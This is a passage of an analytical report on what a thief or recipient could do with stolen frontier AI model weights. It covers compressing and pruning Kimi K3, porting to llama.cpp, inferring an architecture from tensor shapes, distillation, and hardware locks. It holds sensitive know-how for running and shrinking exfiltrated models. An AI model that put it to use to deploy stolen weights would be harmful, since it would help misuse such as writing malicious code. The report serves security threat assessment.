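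LLaMA's users could also help one another, because thousands of people were trying the same files on different machines and anyone who solved a problem could share the solution. In the weeks after the release, llama.cpp's *Inference of Facebook's LLaMA model in pure C/C++* said that new features would probably come "mostly through community contributions". The first version lacked 4-bit support for the kind of processor found in most Windows computers, but the program had it a few weeks later. The code to run the 13-billion-parameter model arrived within a day.

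A group that receives stolen weights in secret cannot ask volunteers for help like this without revealing what it has. It could hire engineers, and a state or a large company would have plenty, but the lack of volunteers would be a serious handicap for a small criminal group. Any such group could still use much of the volunteers' past work, because llama.cpp, the file formats and the compression methods are free for anyone to use. It would need new help only with whatever the existing tools do not support.

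Somebody in the chain could also publish the weights, and then volunteers might come back. But as many might not work openly on a model stolen from OpenAI or Anthropic. Meta was already sharing LLaMA with researchers, and Mensch did not ask for Miqu's removal, but only joked that the person who had posted it might credit Mistral. A company that considered its model dangerous would probably send lawyers, and code-sharing websites would likely cooperate, as GitHub did when it passed on Meta's takedown notice about LLaMA. Private file sharing would continue, but developers would find it harder to work together.

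We know about the leaks of LLaMA, NovelAI's model, Miqu and Llama 3.1 because somebody posted the models publicly. If a thief quietly gave a model to one government, there would be no forum posts showing how long its engineers took to get it running. These leaks are therefore better evidence of what happens after a model is posted publicly than after a private transfer.

Size is the clearest difference between LLaMA and today's largest models. K3 has 43 times as many parameters as the largest LLaMA and 400 times as many as the one people first ran on laptops. Gerganov expected that 4-bit weights would let even the largest LLaMA run on a MacBook with 64 GB of memory. K3's weights take up 1.56 TB even though most are already in 4 bits, so the conversion that made LLaMA practical would shrink K3 little further. To fit K3 into the same MacBook's memory, a recipient would have to compress it to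 less than a fifth of a bit per parameter.

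## How far a terabyte-scale model can be compressed

The smallest working version of K3 seems to be 343 GB, about a fifth of the original size but still more than five times the memory of that MacBook. Hugging Face user prometheusAIR made this version, *Kimi-K3-REAP55-GGUF*, by removing over half of the experts and storing the remaining weights at about two bits each. Files this small are useful to a recipient only if the model keeps most of its ability, and that depends on how the weights are compressed.

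### Rounding a block of weights

Quantization replaces each weight with a nearby value from a short list. The software first divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale, because some parts of a model have much larger weights than others. For a common 4-bit format with 32 weights in a block, Unsloth, a company that makes quantization tools, gives this formula:

weight ≈ whole number × scale of the block

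Suppose a block has only four weights: 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.44. Four bits can represent 16 whole numbers, for example −8 to 7. If the largest weight gets the number 7, the scale is 0.10, and the software divides each weight by 0.10 and rounds the result. Two bits can represent only four whole numbers, −2 to 1, so the largest weight gets the number 1 and the scale is 0.70.

| Original weight | 4-bit number | Restored weight | Error | 2-bit number | Restored weight | Error |
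|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| −0.31 | −3 | −0.30 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.44 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

The average error is about 4 percent of the average weight at 4 bits and 44 percent at 2 bits. One unusually large weight can also make the rest of its block inaccurate. If the first weight were 7.0 instead of 0.70, the 4-bit scale would be 1.0 and the other three weights would round to zero.

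Better formats make smaller errors than this, but there is a limit. If the weights follow a bell curve, no method that stores them in *b* bits each can do better than

average squared error = variance of the weights ÷ 4ᵇ

which is 0.4 percent of the variance at 4 bits, 6 percent at 2 bits and 25 percent at 1 bit. The best existing formats are already within about 10 percent of this limit at 2 bits, according to Kim (2026), in *NariQ*, a paper on compressing models for long tasks. Inventing a better number format would therefore gain a recipient little. Choosing which weights get the most bits can gain much more.

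Formats with fewer than 2 bits per weight store several weights together. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8* describes one that takes 1.56 bits per weight. For every eight weights, the file stores the 11-bit number of the closest pattern in a list of 2,048, along with a scale shared with other weights. A cruder format keeps only each weight's sign and one scale for every 128 weights. Another Hugging Face user, qtum, tried this format on K3 in *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, and the model became unusable.

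### Which parts can spare the bits

A compressed model can use different numbers of bits per weight in different parts. K3's experts take up 92.7 percent of the full-size file by qtum's count, so almost all the possible reduction in size comes from compressing them. qtum stored most of the experts in 1.56 bits per weight, the attention layers in about 4, and the tables that convert tokens to and from lists of numbers in about 6. It left the router at full precision because an error there can send a token to the wrong experts.

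Experts can also do with fewer bits because an error in one affects only the tokens that the router sends to it. Every token passes through all the attention weights, so an error there affects the whole text and carries over into later layers. The engine also combines the results of 16 experts, whose rounding errors partly cancel if they are unrelated. K3 also has a few shared experts, which qtum gave about 5 bits because every token uses them.

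Some experts are rarely used. In one of K3's layers, qtum found that the router chose the most-used expert 57,948 times during a long sample of text and the least-used one 52 times. But an expert that is rarely used in one sample may be essential for another. Kim found a similar problem with the table that produces a model's final scores. Cutting the rows for rare tokens to 1 bit improved results on most texts but worsened them on texts that used those tokens, such as multilingual ones.

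People who compress models therefore measure which weights matter before rounding them. They run sample text through the full model, record how strongly each part responds, and round most accurately where the response is strongest. For K3, the measurement took qtum about 11 hours on a server with eight data-centre chips, and the conversion took less than three more. A recipient of a stolen model could do the same only after getting the full-size model to run, which requires a port and a large machine. Anyone who later got the compressed files would still need the port.

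### What K3 loses

Unsloth's *Kimi K3* reports how often several compressed versions gave their highest score to the same next token as the full model when run on the same text. It also reports perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 2 means that predicting the next token is, on average, as hard as choosing between two equally likely tokens. The average bits in the table are the file size divided by 2.8 trillion parameters.

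| File size | Average bits per parameter | Same first choice as the full model | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,560 GB | 4.5 | identical | 1.46 |
| 861 GB | 2.5 | 90.4% | 1.74 |
| 711 GB | 2.0 | 84.1% | 2.13 |
| 649 GB | 1.9 | 81.2% | 2.36 |
| 594 GB | 1.7 | 78.9% | 2.58 |

The largest file preserves Moonshot's weights exactly. Unsloth calls the 594 GB file "1-bit" and the 861 GB file "2-bit", but those names describe only the most heavily compressed parts.

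These percentages measure agreement, not how many tasks the model can do. A different first choice may be harmless, such as "large" instead of "big", or it may be a wrong digit that ruins a calculation. Disagreements also add up over a long text. If each token had an independent 78.9 percent chance of matching, 32 tokens in a row would all match only about once in 2,000 attempts. Unsloth later tested a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, and found that a version with 77 percent agreement on single tokens had only about 8 percent agreement over 32. That is still far more than if the disagreements were independent, so they probably cluster in places where several words would do. Unsloth now considers its single-token figure a poor guide to actual use. Unsloth has an interest in good results because it makes the tools and distributes the compressed files.

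Careless compression does far more damage. Unsloth reports that another maker's 619 GB version of K3 had a perplexity of 54.6, 21 times that of Unsloth's 594 GB file. A competing 725 GB version had a perplexity of 96, 45 times that of Unsloth's 711 GB file. Unsloth names neither maker and gives no details of the test, so the competing versions may be better than these figures suggest. Large differences between files of similar size are still plausible, since qtum warns that it is easy to compress the attention layers as hard as the experts by mistake.

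qtum also provides an outside check on Unsloth's numbers. On the same machine and text, the full model had a perplexity of 1.35, Unsloth's 594 GB version 1.88, and qtum's own 579 GB version 1.92. A skilled amateur could thus roughly match the company. The test was small, at about 6,000 tokens of English Wikipedia, and qtum had used text from the same collection to decide which weights mattered, which may flatter the home-made version. A perplexity as low as 1.35 also suggests that K3 had memorized much of this text, so the test says little about how compression affects new work.

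### Long tasks

A recipient who wants a stolen model for hacking or research would probably run it as an agent. In DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, an agent calls tools about 150 times per task on average. If each call had a 0.1 percent chance of an error that ruined the task, the agent would succeed 86 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent if the chance were 0.3 percent. A loss of accuracy from compression that is hard to detect in a short test can therefore greatly reduce an agent's success rate on long tasks.

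Kim compares versions of Qwen3.8-27B, which has about a hundredth of K3's parameters. One 3-bit version scored 96.9 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 97.7 percent for the 16-bit original, but it solved only 63 percent as many DeepSWE tasks. No existing version at 3 bits or fewer solved more than 72 percent as many of these tasks as the original, and one at 2.27 bits solved 32 percent as many. The DeepSWE results come from tests published by Unsloth, which made some of the versions tested.

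Kim then compressed the model with a new method, which considers only the tokens that the model writes during agent sessions and ignores the long tool outputs in between. The 3-bit version solved 47 of the 113 tasks, the 2.5-bit version solved 46, and the original solved 44, so the differences could be due to chance. The 2-bit version solved 33. The sample text also affected performance. An earlier 2-bit version tuned only on coding sessions scored 77 percent on AIME, and adding general text raised this to 86. Kim works for Nari Labs, which released the files, and ran each DeepSWE task only once, so somebody else should repeat the test. If the result holds for much larger models, a recipient could cut such a model to about 2.5 bits per weight and still have a capable agent.

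At 4 bits the damage is smaller but can be hard to see. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on simulated customer-service tasks with 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit weights. The final scores did not change significantly in any of ten comparisons. But for one model, the share of tool calls that named a tool the agent didn't have rose from 19.5 to 38.3 percent. The agent usually recovered, because the test allowed ten failed calls per task. When Jang and colleagues counted only successes with at most two failed calls, the 4-bit version scored 17 points below the 16-bit version. Most of the other models showed no significant damage. The mistakes were nearly always ones that the model already made at 16 bits, so models that rarely made them at 16 bits got little worse.

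That finding is relevant to misuse because an intruder in a network may set off an alarm in fewer than ten failed attempts. Other results also suggest that the loss depends on the task. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites a study by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit weights reduced agents' performance by 1 to 3 percent on tool use but by 10 to 15 percent on real-world applications. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) finds that coding agents with 4-bit weights can keep their final accuracy while failing in different ways.

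Below 3 bits, small models tend to get worse abruptly. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a study of tool use in Polish, a 7-billion-parameter model did about equally well from 8 bits down to 3 and then failed at 2. Larger models seem to degrade less. In 2025, Unsloth tested DeepSeek V3.1, a large open-weight model, on a set of programming exercises. The full model scored 71.6 percent, and compressed versions scored 69.7 percent at 4 bits, 65.8 at 2 bits and 55.7 at 1 bit. These exercises are much shorter than DeepSWE tasks.

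Unsloth's advice on 1-bit versions has been inconsistent. In its notes on Qwen3.8-27B, Unsloth warns against using them as agents, because they repeat themselves and fail to call tools, and recommends them only for short factual questions. But in November 2026 it reported that a 1-bit version of the larger DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 65.8 percent on DeepSWE. It did not report the full model's score alongside this one, so we cannot tell how much the compression lowered performance.

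For K3 itself, the evidence on task performance is mostly anecdotal. In a discussion on Unsloth's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* page, a user asked both the 2-bit version and Moonshot's online service to program an animation of a bursting aquarium. Both did, but another user noticed that the glass had disappeared in the 2-bit version's animation. Someone else wished Unsloth would have an outside organization run proper benchmarks. Results on other models suggest that the 861 GB version would handle most short tasks well, but its losses on long ones could be anywhere from slight to severe.

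A recipient of stolen weights would have to test how far the model can be compressed. *Lessons from GGUF Evaluations*, a newsletter article by kaitchup, points out that some models collapse under compression that others tolerate, and that users may not notice unless they also test the original. Someone with only the compressed files could compare the model's answers with those of the version the developer sells, but only if the developer had released the model.

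### Why K3 shrinks less than LLaMA

Storing LLaMA in 4 bits instead of 16 reduced the size of its smallest version by 70 percent, with little obvious harm. The same 70 percent reduction would bring K3 down to about 470 GB, or 1.3 bits per parameter. Unsloth lists a compressed file of almost that size for an unnamed large model whose other figures match K3's. The compressed model's top choice for the next token matches the full model's only 66 percent of the time.

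The difference comes from how Moonshot trained K3. Developers normally train models with weights of 16 bits or more, but running a model doesn't require most of that precision, so LLaMA's users could discard it. Moonshot used quantization-aware training, which rounds the weights during training so that the model learns to work well with the rounded values and loses little accuracy. Unsloth tested a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that Google had trained this way, and it scored 67.07 percent on a general knowledge test at 4 bits, against 67.15 percent for the 16-bit version. Because Moonshot had already removed the unnecessary precision from K3, anyone who compresses it further has to remove information that the model uses.

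Smaller versions of Kimi K2.6, a predecessor of K3 that Moonshot also released in 4-bit form, show how quickly the losses grow. In ubergarm's *Kimi-K2.6-GGUF*, the full-size file takes up 584 GB and has a perplexity of 1.84. Perplexity is only 7 percent higher at 417 GB, at 1.98, but climbs to 2.22 at 353 GB, 2.67 at 290 GB and 3.33 at 235 GB. The page recommends the 235 GB version "only for the desperate". If K3 behaves similarly, a recipient could shrink it to about 1.1 TB with little loss of quality, but would lose more with each further reduction.

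However, a model released in 4 bits is no harder to run than a 16-bit model with the same number of parameters. Qwen3.8-2.4T, an open-weight model with 2.4 trillion parameters, takes up 4.9 TB at 16 bits. Unsloth shrank it to 397 GB, a saving of 91 percent, compared with 62 percent for its smallest K3 file. Much of Qwen's saving comes from getting down to 4 bits, where K3 started. In the same 1.56-bit format, Qwen takes up 508 GB and K3 594 GB, which is 1.7 bits per parameter for both. The format of a stolen closed model would affect how long it takes to copy, but the number of parameters largely determines how small a recipient can make it.

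### Removing experts

A recipient could also delete some experts instead of storing all of them less precisely. qtum removed 64 of the 896 experts in each of K3's expert layers, choosing those that had contributed least on the sample text. This cut the file from 579 to 540 GB, small enough to fit into a computer with 512 GB of memory, which is 550 billion bytes because memory makers count in binary units. Perplexity rose from 1.92 to 1.96, a change smaller than the uncertainty of the measurement.

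prometheusAIR cut the 343 GB version much more drastically, keeping only 400 experts per layer. To choose them, prometheusAIR used a method from the chip company Cerebras that scores each expert by the strength of its output and the weight the router gives it. The experts that were kept made up 45 percent of the original number and accounted for 78 percent of the total score. prometheusAIR writes that Cerebras removed half of the experts from a 480-billion-parameter coding model and kept 97.6 percent of its coding ability.

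The sample text affects which abilities the model loses. prometheusAIR used code, technical English, tool calls and long documents, but no languages other than English, and expects the model to be weaker in those languages and in subjects far from the sample. The model found a hidden piece of information in long texts in all 15 attempts, but nobody ran a standard benchmark or tested whether it could complete tasks with tools. Weakness in other languages and subjects would be a serious defect for a business that wanted a general assistant, but a criminal group that wanted only to write malicious code might hardly notice it. The group could also choose sample text to suit that purpose.

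Removing experts saves memory but barely increases speed, because each token still passes through 16 experts per layer. Pruning also works less well on models without experts, because every token uses all the weights, leaving no idle blocks to delete.

### Training a smaller model

A recipient could also use the stolen model to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. Rivals already do this with the answers that developers sell, but someone with the weights can do it more thoroughly. Customers usually see only the text of an answer, while the recipient can see the score that the model gave to every token in its vocabulary at every step, and can train the smaller model to reproduce them. The developer also cannot detect the recipient's queries or cut off access.

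The small model could use a public architecture that llama.cpp already supports instead of the stolen model's, so the people who received it would not need a port. Whoever did the distilling would still need to port the stolen model, and would need enough computing power to generate a large amount of text with it and train the small model on that text. Distillation would therefore suit a state or company that wanted to pass the stolen model's abilities on to less well-equipped partners.

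The small model would store fewer facts and probably do worse on difficult tasks. Current small models give a rough idea of the gap. Qwen3.8-27B runs in 17 GB of memory at 4 bits. Unsloth lists its scores as 42.2 percent on DeepSWE and 73.0 percent on Terminal Bench, a test of command-line work, compared with 67.5 and 88.3 percent for K3. The tests may not have used identical settings, and distilling a stolen model might produce a better small model than Qwen's developers could. But small models are improving without stolen weights. The previous 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored only 13.3 percent on DeepSWE, so a distilled model might soon be no better than one that anybody can download.

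### How large the closed models might be

How much compression would help with a stolen closed model depends on the model's size, which developers keep secret. Outsiders can estimate it from the speed of the answers, because a machine must read the active weights for every token. For example, a machine that reads 8 TB of memory per second and produces 80 tokens per second can read at most 100 GB per token, which is 200 billion active parameters at 4 bits each. The observer has to guess the machine and the number of bits, and some engines produce several tokens per pass, which would make the estimate too low.

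A model's speed also indicates only its active parameters, while the memory it needs depends on its total parameters. Unsloth puts K3's active parameters at 104 billion, or one in 27 of the total, and Qwen3.8-2.4T uses about one in 25. A closed model with 200 billion active parameters would have around 5 trillion in total at a similar ratio, but 2 trillion if it used one in ten. Outsiders can make a similar estimate from prices, with the further problem that they don't know the company's profit margin.

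Another way to estimate the size of closed models is to compare them with open models of known size. Unsloth lists the open model K3 at 67.5 percent on DeepSWE, compared with 59.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 70.0 for its Claude Fable 5 and 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A few trillion parameters are evidently enough to come close to the closed models of mid-2026 on this test. The closed models could still be larger, or smaller if their developers train them better, and newer ones may be larger than their predecessors. None of these methods can narrow the range to much less than 1 to 10 trillion parameters, so the table below gives the memory needed for the weights alone across that whole range.

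| Total parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 1 TB | 0.5 TB | 0.25 TB |
| 2.8 trillion (K3) | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB | 0.7 TB |
| 5 trillion | 10 TB | 5 TB | 2.5 TB | 1.25 TB |
| 10 trillion | 20 TB | 10 TB | 5 TB | 2.5 TB |

Real files are larger than the table's figures. K3 is 11 percent larger at 4 bits, and Unsloth's 2-bit version is 23 percent larger. With the same 23 percent added, a 5-trillion-parameter model at 2 bits would take up about 1.5 TB, nearly as much as the full K3. A 10-trillion-parameter model would take up about 3.1 TB, and the compression could still make it worse at long tasks.

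## Whether outsiders can run an unpublished architecture

Even a small model cannot be run until an inference engine supports its architecture. The past leaks do not show how long outsiders would need to add that support without the developer's help. Open-weight models with new architectures provide better evidence, because some of their developers briefed outsiders in advance and others left them to work from the published files.

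### What was new in Kimi K3

The developers of vLLM and SGLang needed Moonshot's help with K3, because several of its components conflicted with the way their engines worked.

The largest change is Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the method used in the 69 attention layers that keep a fixed-size summary of the conversation. In an ordinary layer, the KV cache entries for earlier tokens never change, so if two users send the same long document, the engine can compute the document's entries once and use them for both. A KDA layer overwrites its summary at every token, so the engine cannot return to an earlier point.

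Some common ways of speeding up a model require undoing recent steps. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts a few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model rejects some of them, an ordinary layer drops their cache entries, but a KDA layer has already mixed the rejected tokens into its summary. The system can save a copy of the summary after each drafted token, but the copies take so much memory that they limit how many users it can serve. LMSYS's version stores only the inputs to each step, which take 1/32 of the space, and recalculates the summary for the accepted tokens.

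Requests that shared a document caused similar trouble. In a preview from the week before K3's release, vLLM (2026) explains that its engine stored KDA summaries in blocks of several thousand tokens. Two requests with almost the same text could share nothing if they diverged before the end of a block. The vLLM and Moonshot developers changed the core of the engine so that a match could also end inside a block.

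K3 also connects its layers using an unusual method called Attention Residuals. In most models, each layer adds its result to a running total and passes the total on. A K3 layer instead receives a weighted mix of up to nine earlier results, and the weighting differs from token to token. SGLang's standard code for linking layers did not support this.

K3 also changes how the experts work. Most models send each token to the experts as a full list of numbers. K3 uses LatentMoE, a method from Nvidia that first compresses the list from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 and expands the experts' combined result afterwards. This makes each expert smaller, so the model can have more of them with a similar amount of computation. The experts also use a new activation function, SiTU. An activation function is a fixed formula that a model applies to its numbers between multiplications. LMSYS found that none of SGLang's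 existing fast code for experts worked unmodified, and vLLM's fast code for 4-bit experts did not support SiTU.

Much of this work went into serving many users quickly. A recipient who holds one conversation at a time needs only code that computes the model's outputs correctly, and can do without speculative decoding and shared documents.

### Support on the day of release

Moonshot gave the vLLM team details of the architecture before the release. It also contributed the first version of the K3 code and its own method for caching KDA summaries. Moonshot and vLLM approved a few companies to test the software early. At vLLM's suggestion, Moonshot announced the model about ten days before publishing the weights, so that the engine developers could work on a finished checkpoint instead of one that was still changing. vLLM had also supported several earlier Kimi models from their first day. Its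 developers write that such support is "rarely one pull request written after a release announcement" (a pull request is a proposed change to a program's code).

Even so, the software was barely ready that day. vLLM could offer K3 only as a prepackaged bundle because its K3 support depended on unreleased versions of other programs.

Umans, a self-funded company that sells access to open models, also had K3 online on 27 July, without any of this help. Its *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes starting with only the public download and no briefing from Moonshot. Within a day the company's first installation was passing tests of tool use, and its changes to the engines were small. Umans credits SGLang and vLLM for this, since both had published their K3 support that day.

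The Umans example therefore provides little evidence about how long a port takes to write, but a lot about how quickly one spreads. Once two teams had finished the work, any competent company with enough chips could use it. The same would be true of a stolen model if the first recipient to write a port shared it along with the weights. If that recipient kept the port secret, the others would have to write their own.

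### The volunteers' ports

The volunteers behind llama.cpp had less help. Just after the release, Hugging Face user Kuber Mehta published conversion tools for K3 and warned that no llama.cpp version could load the model yet. He also judged in *Kimi-K3-GGUF* that less work remained than the model's size suggested. llama.cpp already supported Kimi Linear, an earlier Moonshot model with KDA, and K3's configuration file labels the text part of the architecture as Kimi Linear. The missing pieces were mainly Attention Residuals, LatentMoE, SiTU, some extra gates and image input.

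By 28 July, one day after Moonshot published the weights, a user had K3 running on the developer pwilkin's unfinished version of llama.cpp, according to GrEarl's *Kimi-K3-GGUF*. The user loaded GrEarl's compressed copy of about 930 GB onto a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips and got 17.5 tokens per second. K3 answered factual questions, followed instructions and produced well-formed tool requests. GrEarl did not own a machine that could hold the model, so the report relies on one user's account.

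That version crashed on machines without a graphics chip and could not handle images. It also had no code to separate K3's reasoning from its answer, so the answer could end up in the reasoning field and leave the answer field empty. Unsloth soon published its own variant with image support and some corrections. llama.cpp's main version probably added K3 support within weeks. Daily News' *llama.cpp Release b10853 Adds Recurrent-State Rollback Support for Kimi-K3* reports on a release, apparently from early September, that improved speculative decoding for K3, which implies that llama.cpp could already run the model.

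One day is short, but the hardest part of the port was already done. Moonshot released Kimi Linear at the end of October 2025, and llama.cpp did not include it until early February 2026, more than three months later. An early attempt to add it stalled. *UPSTREAM PR #18755*, posted by loci-dev, reproduces the second proposal, in which the developer noted that it changed 18 files, compared with 51 in the first.

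NewReleases' *github ggml-org/llama.cpp b7957* lists the changes that took up some of the time. The developer first wrote special KDA code for particular processors, then removed it all and rebuilt KDA from operations llama.cpp already had, so it would run on any hardware. A reviewer found logical errors in the script that converts the weights. Several other changes only removed blank lines and stray spaces to satisfy automatic checks.

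A recipient of stolen weights would not have to meet such standards. It needs only a port that works on its own machines, however untidy the code, and can pay people to work on it full time. A professional team with the same information would therefore probably have needed less than the volunteers' three months. But a secret team would not have that information. The Kimi Linear volunteers could read Moonshot's paper, run its reference code, and borrow from llama.cpp's port of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, which has a similar kind of attention.

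The Qwen3-Next port took about two and a half months, from September to late November 2025, and the result was not always fast. Weekly Project News, a newsletter on software projects, describes a user's complaint that the coding version of the model produced 7.7 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, when 20 to 30 or more would be expected for its size. The engine was apparently reading more of the weights than each token required. So a first port may be good enough for someone who wants a few answers but too slow for a business.

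More conventional models take much less time. On 2 April 2026, the newest llama.cpp release lacked support for Google's Gemma 4. PyPI's *llama cpp pydist*, a log of the program's releases, lists that support two builds later. These cases suggest that volunteers need days to support a new architecture that combines familiar parts and months to support one with an unfamiliar part, provided they know what that part is supposed to do.

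### Weights without documentation

Someone with only a checkpoint has to work out the design from the names and shapes of its tables. This can reveal a surprising amount. In K3's files, as Mehta converted them, one table per expert layer has the shape 3,072 × 3,584 × 896, and its name includes an abbreviation for "experts". It is easy to guess that there are 896 experts per layer. Each expert has three tables of this size, and there are 92 such layers, so the experts contain

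3 × 3,072 × 3,584 × 896 × 92 ≈ 2.72 trillion parameters

GrEarl gives the same figure. The smaller number, 3,584, is half the length of the list that represents a token elsewhere in the model, so an engineer who knew Nvidia's paper would suspect LatentMoE. The tables also differ between layers in a regular pattern. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, says K3 uses ordinary attention in every fourth layer and in the last one, and a recipient could see that from the files.

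But a calculation can depend on choices that leave no trace in the weights. Moonshot keeps these in K3's configuration file and program code.

| Part of K3 | What names and shapes suggest | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 896 per layer, and the size of each | That 16 run for each token; the SiTU formula and its two constants |
| KDA layers | Which layers use something other than ordinary attention | The rule for updating the summary |
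| Attention Residuals | That each layer has small extra tables | That the model groups earlier results into blocks of 12 layers |
| Ordinary attention | Which layers have it, and its dimensions | That these layers get no separate signal for the order of the tokens |

A table's shape can also be misleading. One table in each KDA layer has 128 entries, but GrEarl found that the model uses only the first 96. The engine must also apply a formula to those entries before using them.

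A recipient can test guesses about such choices by running the model on ordinary text and measuring how well it predicts the next token. How long this takes depends on whether a right guess measurably improves the predictions while other guesses are still wrong. Suppose there are ten unknown settings with five plausible values each. If the recipient can test each setting separately, 10 × 5 = 50 trials are enough. If the output stays meaningless until all ten are right, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations to try. At two minutes per trial, about the time GrEarl's tester needed to load K3, 50 trials would take less than two hours on one server, and trying every combination would take about 37 years.

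Real models are probably closer to the easy case. In *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter suggests trying each standard activation function and keeping the one with the best benchmark results. The commenter adds that language models are "weirdly resilient", so even the wrong function might partly work. If it does, the recipient can improve the port one setting at a time. The commenter doubts that brute force could settle the whole design of a frontier model, which has too many tables.

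Trial and error works only for choices that the recipient can list. If KDA had never been published, a recipient would see 69 layers with tables of unfamiliar shapes and would have to invent a rule that made sense of them. Another commenter estimated that this would take anywhere between "many person-months and millions of person-years", depending on how many novelties the architecture contained. The same commenter said that getting Google's Gemma to work properly took a fair amount of effort, even with a paper and a faulty implementation to start from.

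The upper end of that range is too high. A leading AI company has a few thousand employees and develops a model in a few years, which comes to perhaps 10,000 person-years for everything it does, including sales. Working out a finished design from its weights should not take more work than developing it did. The lower end is more plausible for a design with one or two secret components. Volunteers needed about three months to add KDA with a full description, so a good team might need several months without one. Specialists may also recognize everything in a company's secret design, in which case weeks could be enough. Nobody outside the companies knows how unusual their architectures are.

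The main objection in the discussion is that the problem would seldom arise. The person who gave the estimate thinks the scenario is unrealistic, and according to another reply, anyone able to steal the weights could very likely also steal part of the code. RAND and Banerjee expect the same. A server that answers customers' questions must hold both the weights and the software that runs them, so an intruder who copies one can usually copy the other. But a thief who takes a checkpoint from a storage system, or an employee who carries out a few drives, might get only the weights.

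For the same reason, models that run on phones or in browsers would not be a good test of whether outsiders can run undocumented weights. The device must hold software that runs the model, so someone who extracts the weights can also extract or study that software.

The recipient may still have to port stolen code, because the developer may have written it for its own chips and connected it to internal systems that the recipient lacks. But even code that the recipient cannot run contains every formula and constant. The recipient would be in about the same position as the llama.cpp volunteers, who had to rewrite Moonshot's published code for another engine and got K3 to produce text within a day.

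### Ports that are wrong without anyone noticing

A port can produce fluent text and still contain mistakes. LMSYS found one in its method for speculative decoding, in which the engine recalculates the KDA summary for the tokens it has accepted. An early version also recalculated one of the values that go into the summary, using a slightly different formula from the main code. The outputs all looked correct, but the summary drifted from its proper value. The developers fixed this by reusing the value the main code had stored, after which the recalculated summary matched the main code's bit for bit.

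A cruder error affected SparkInfer, an engine that some people use to run K3 across several small machines. vcruz305's *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, which offers a 330 GB version of K3, reports that when SparkInfer divided the work among machines, it skipped the shared experts on every token, even though their weights were in memory. It also skipped a step that adjusts the scale of the other experts' results and one of the gates in the attention layers. The uploader had published speed measurements before the error was found, and withdrew them after verifying a fix on 11 August, two weeks after K3's release. This is the uploader's own account, and it does not compare the model's answers before and after the fix.

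Image input is also easy to get wrong. While adding it for Kimi K2.5, the llama.cpp developers accidentally swapped the width and height of pictures, according to NewReleases' *github ggml-org/llama.cpp b8003*. They caught the error before the release.

Engine developers find such mistakes by comparing their port with a version they know to be right. According to a comment in llama.cpp's *model: support gemma 4* (2026), a developer compared the numbers inside the model with those from a published implementation and adjusted a setting to make them agree. Mehta checked all 2,760 tables of his K3 conversion against Moonshot's and found no differences. GrEarl compared 28 sample conversations byte by byte with the output of Moonshot's formatting program. Such comparisons can pinpoint an error, because the first number that differs shows which step went wrong.

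A recipient with bare weights has no correct version of its own to compare with. It could compare the model's answers with those of the version that the developer sells, or its benchmark scores with the announced ones, but this would only reveal that there was a large error, not where it was. Moonshot has tested outside companies that host its models this way, comparing their tool requests with those from its own service. vLLM lists such checks among the final steps before K3's release. vLLM's developers had also worked with Moonshot's engineers to correct tool requests from the earlier Kimi K2.

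Someone who received an unreleased model could not make these comparisons. They might conclude that the model was simply less capable than expected, as early users of LLaMA did because of poor default settings. The damage would probably resemble that from heavy compression, where short answers look fine but long tasks fail more often. That matters much more to a group that wants an agent for hacking than to someone who wants a chatbot without safeguards.

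### Coding agents

AI agents that write software could shorten all of this work. They are well suited to porting code when there is a correct version to compare with, because an agent can run its code, see where the numbers first differ and try again without help. K3 itself writes code well and anyone can download it, so a recipient could use it without revealing the stolen model to a company that sells such agents.

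We cannot tell from the K3 ports how much agents already contribute. The one-day port may have been fast because of agents, or because of pwilkin's experience and the existing Kimi Linear code. Agents would also help less with undocumented weights, because they could test guesses quickly but would have no layer-by-layer reference to show which guess was wrong. Still, agents are well suited to the tedious work of trying many small variations and keeping the best, so person-month estimates made before such agents existed are likely too high for recipients in 2026.

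### Deliberate locks

A developer could also deliberately make its model hard to run on other machines. Clifford and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of doing this in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*. One changes the weights so that the model stops working when someone quantizes it. The other ties the model's calculations to a trait of one type of chip, such as the number of clock cycles an operation takes, so that the model gives poor results on other types. They found that both were feasible and added very little work or delay for the rightful owner.

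The first kind of lock would make file size a more serious obstacle. If nobody could store a model in fewer than 16 bits per parameter, it would need four times as much memory as at 4 bits. But the developer also wants small weights, because they make the model cheaper to serve. It would have to give up some of that saving or find a lock that still allows its own format.

Clifford and colleagues aim to make unauthorized use inconvenient, and they accept that someone with the right hardware or the ability to modify the model substantially could get past such a lock. States and large companies are most likely to have both. They could buy the same chips if the developer uses a common type, or train the stolen model further until it worked on their own chips. A small criminal group would find either much harder, but it would already have the most trouble finding a machine that could run a model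 of this size.

Encryption would be a stronger barrier if only the developer's chips held the key. A thief who copied the encrypted files from storage could not run the model on other hardware. But the chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, and an intruder who controlled the servers might be able to copy the decrypted weights.

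## The difference between running a model and serving it at scale

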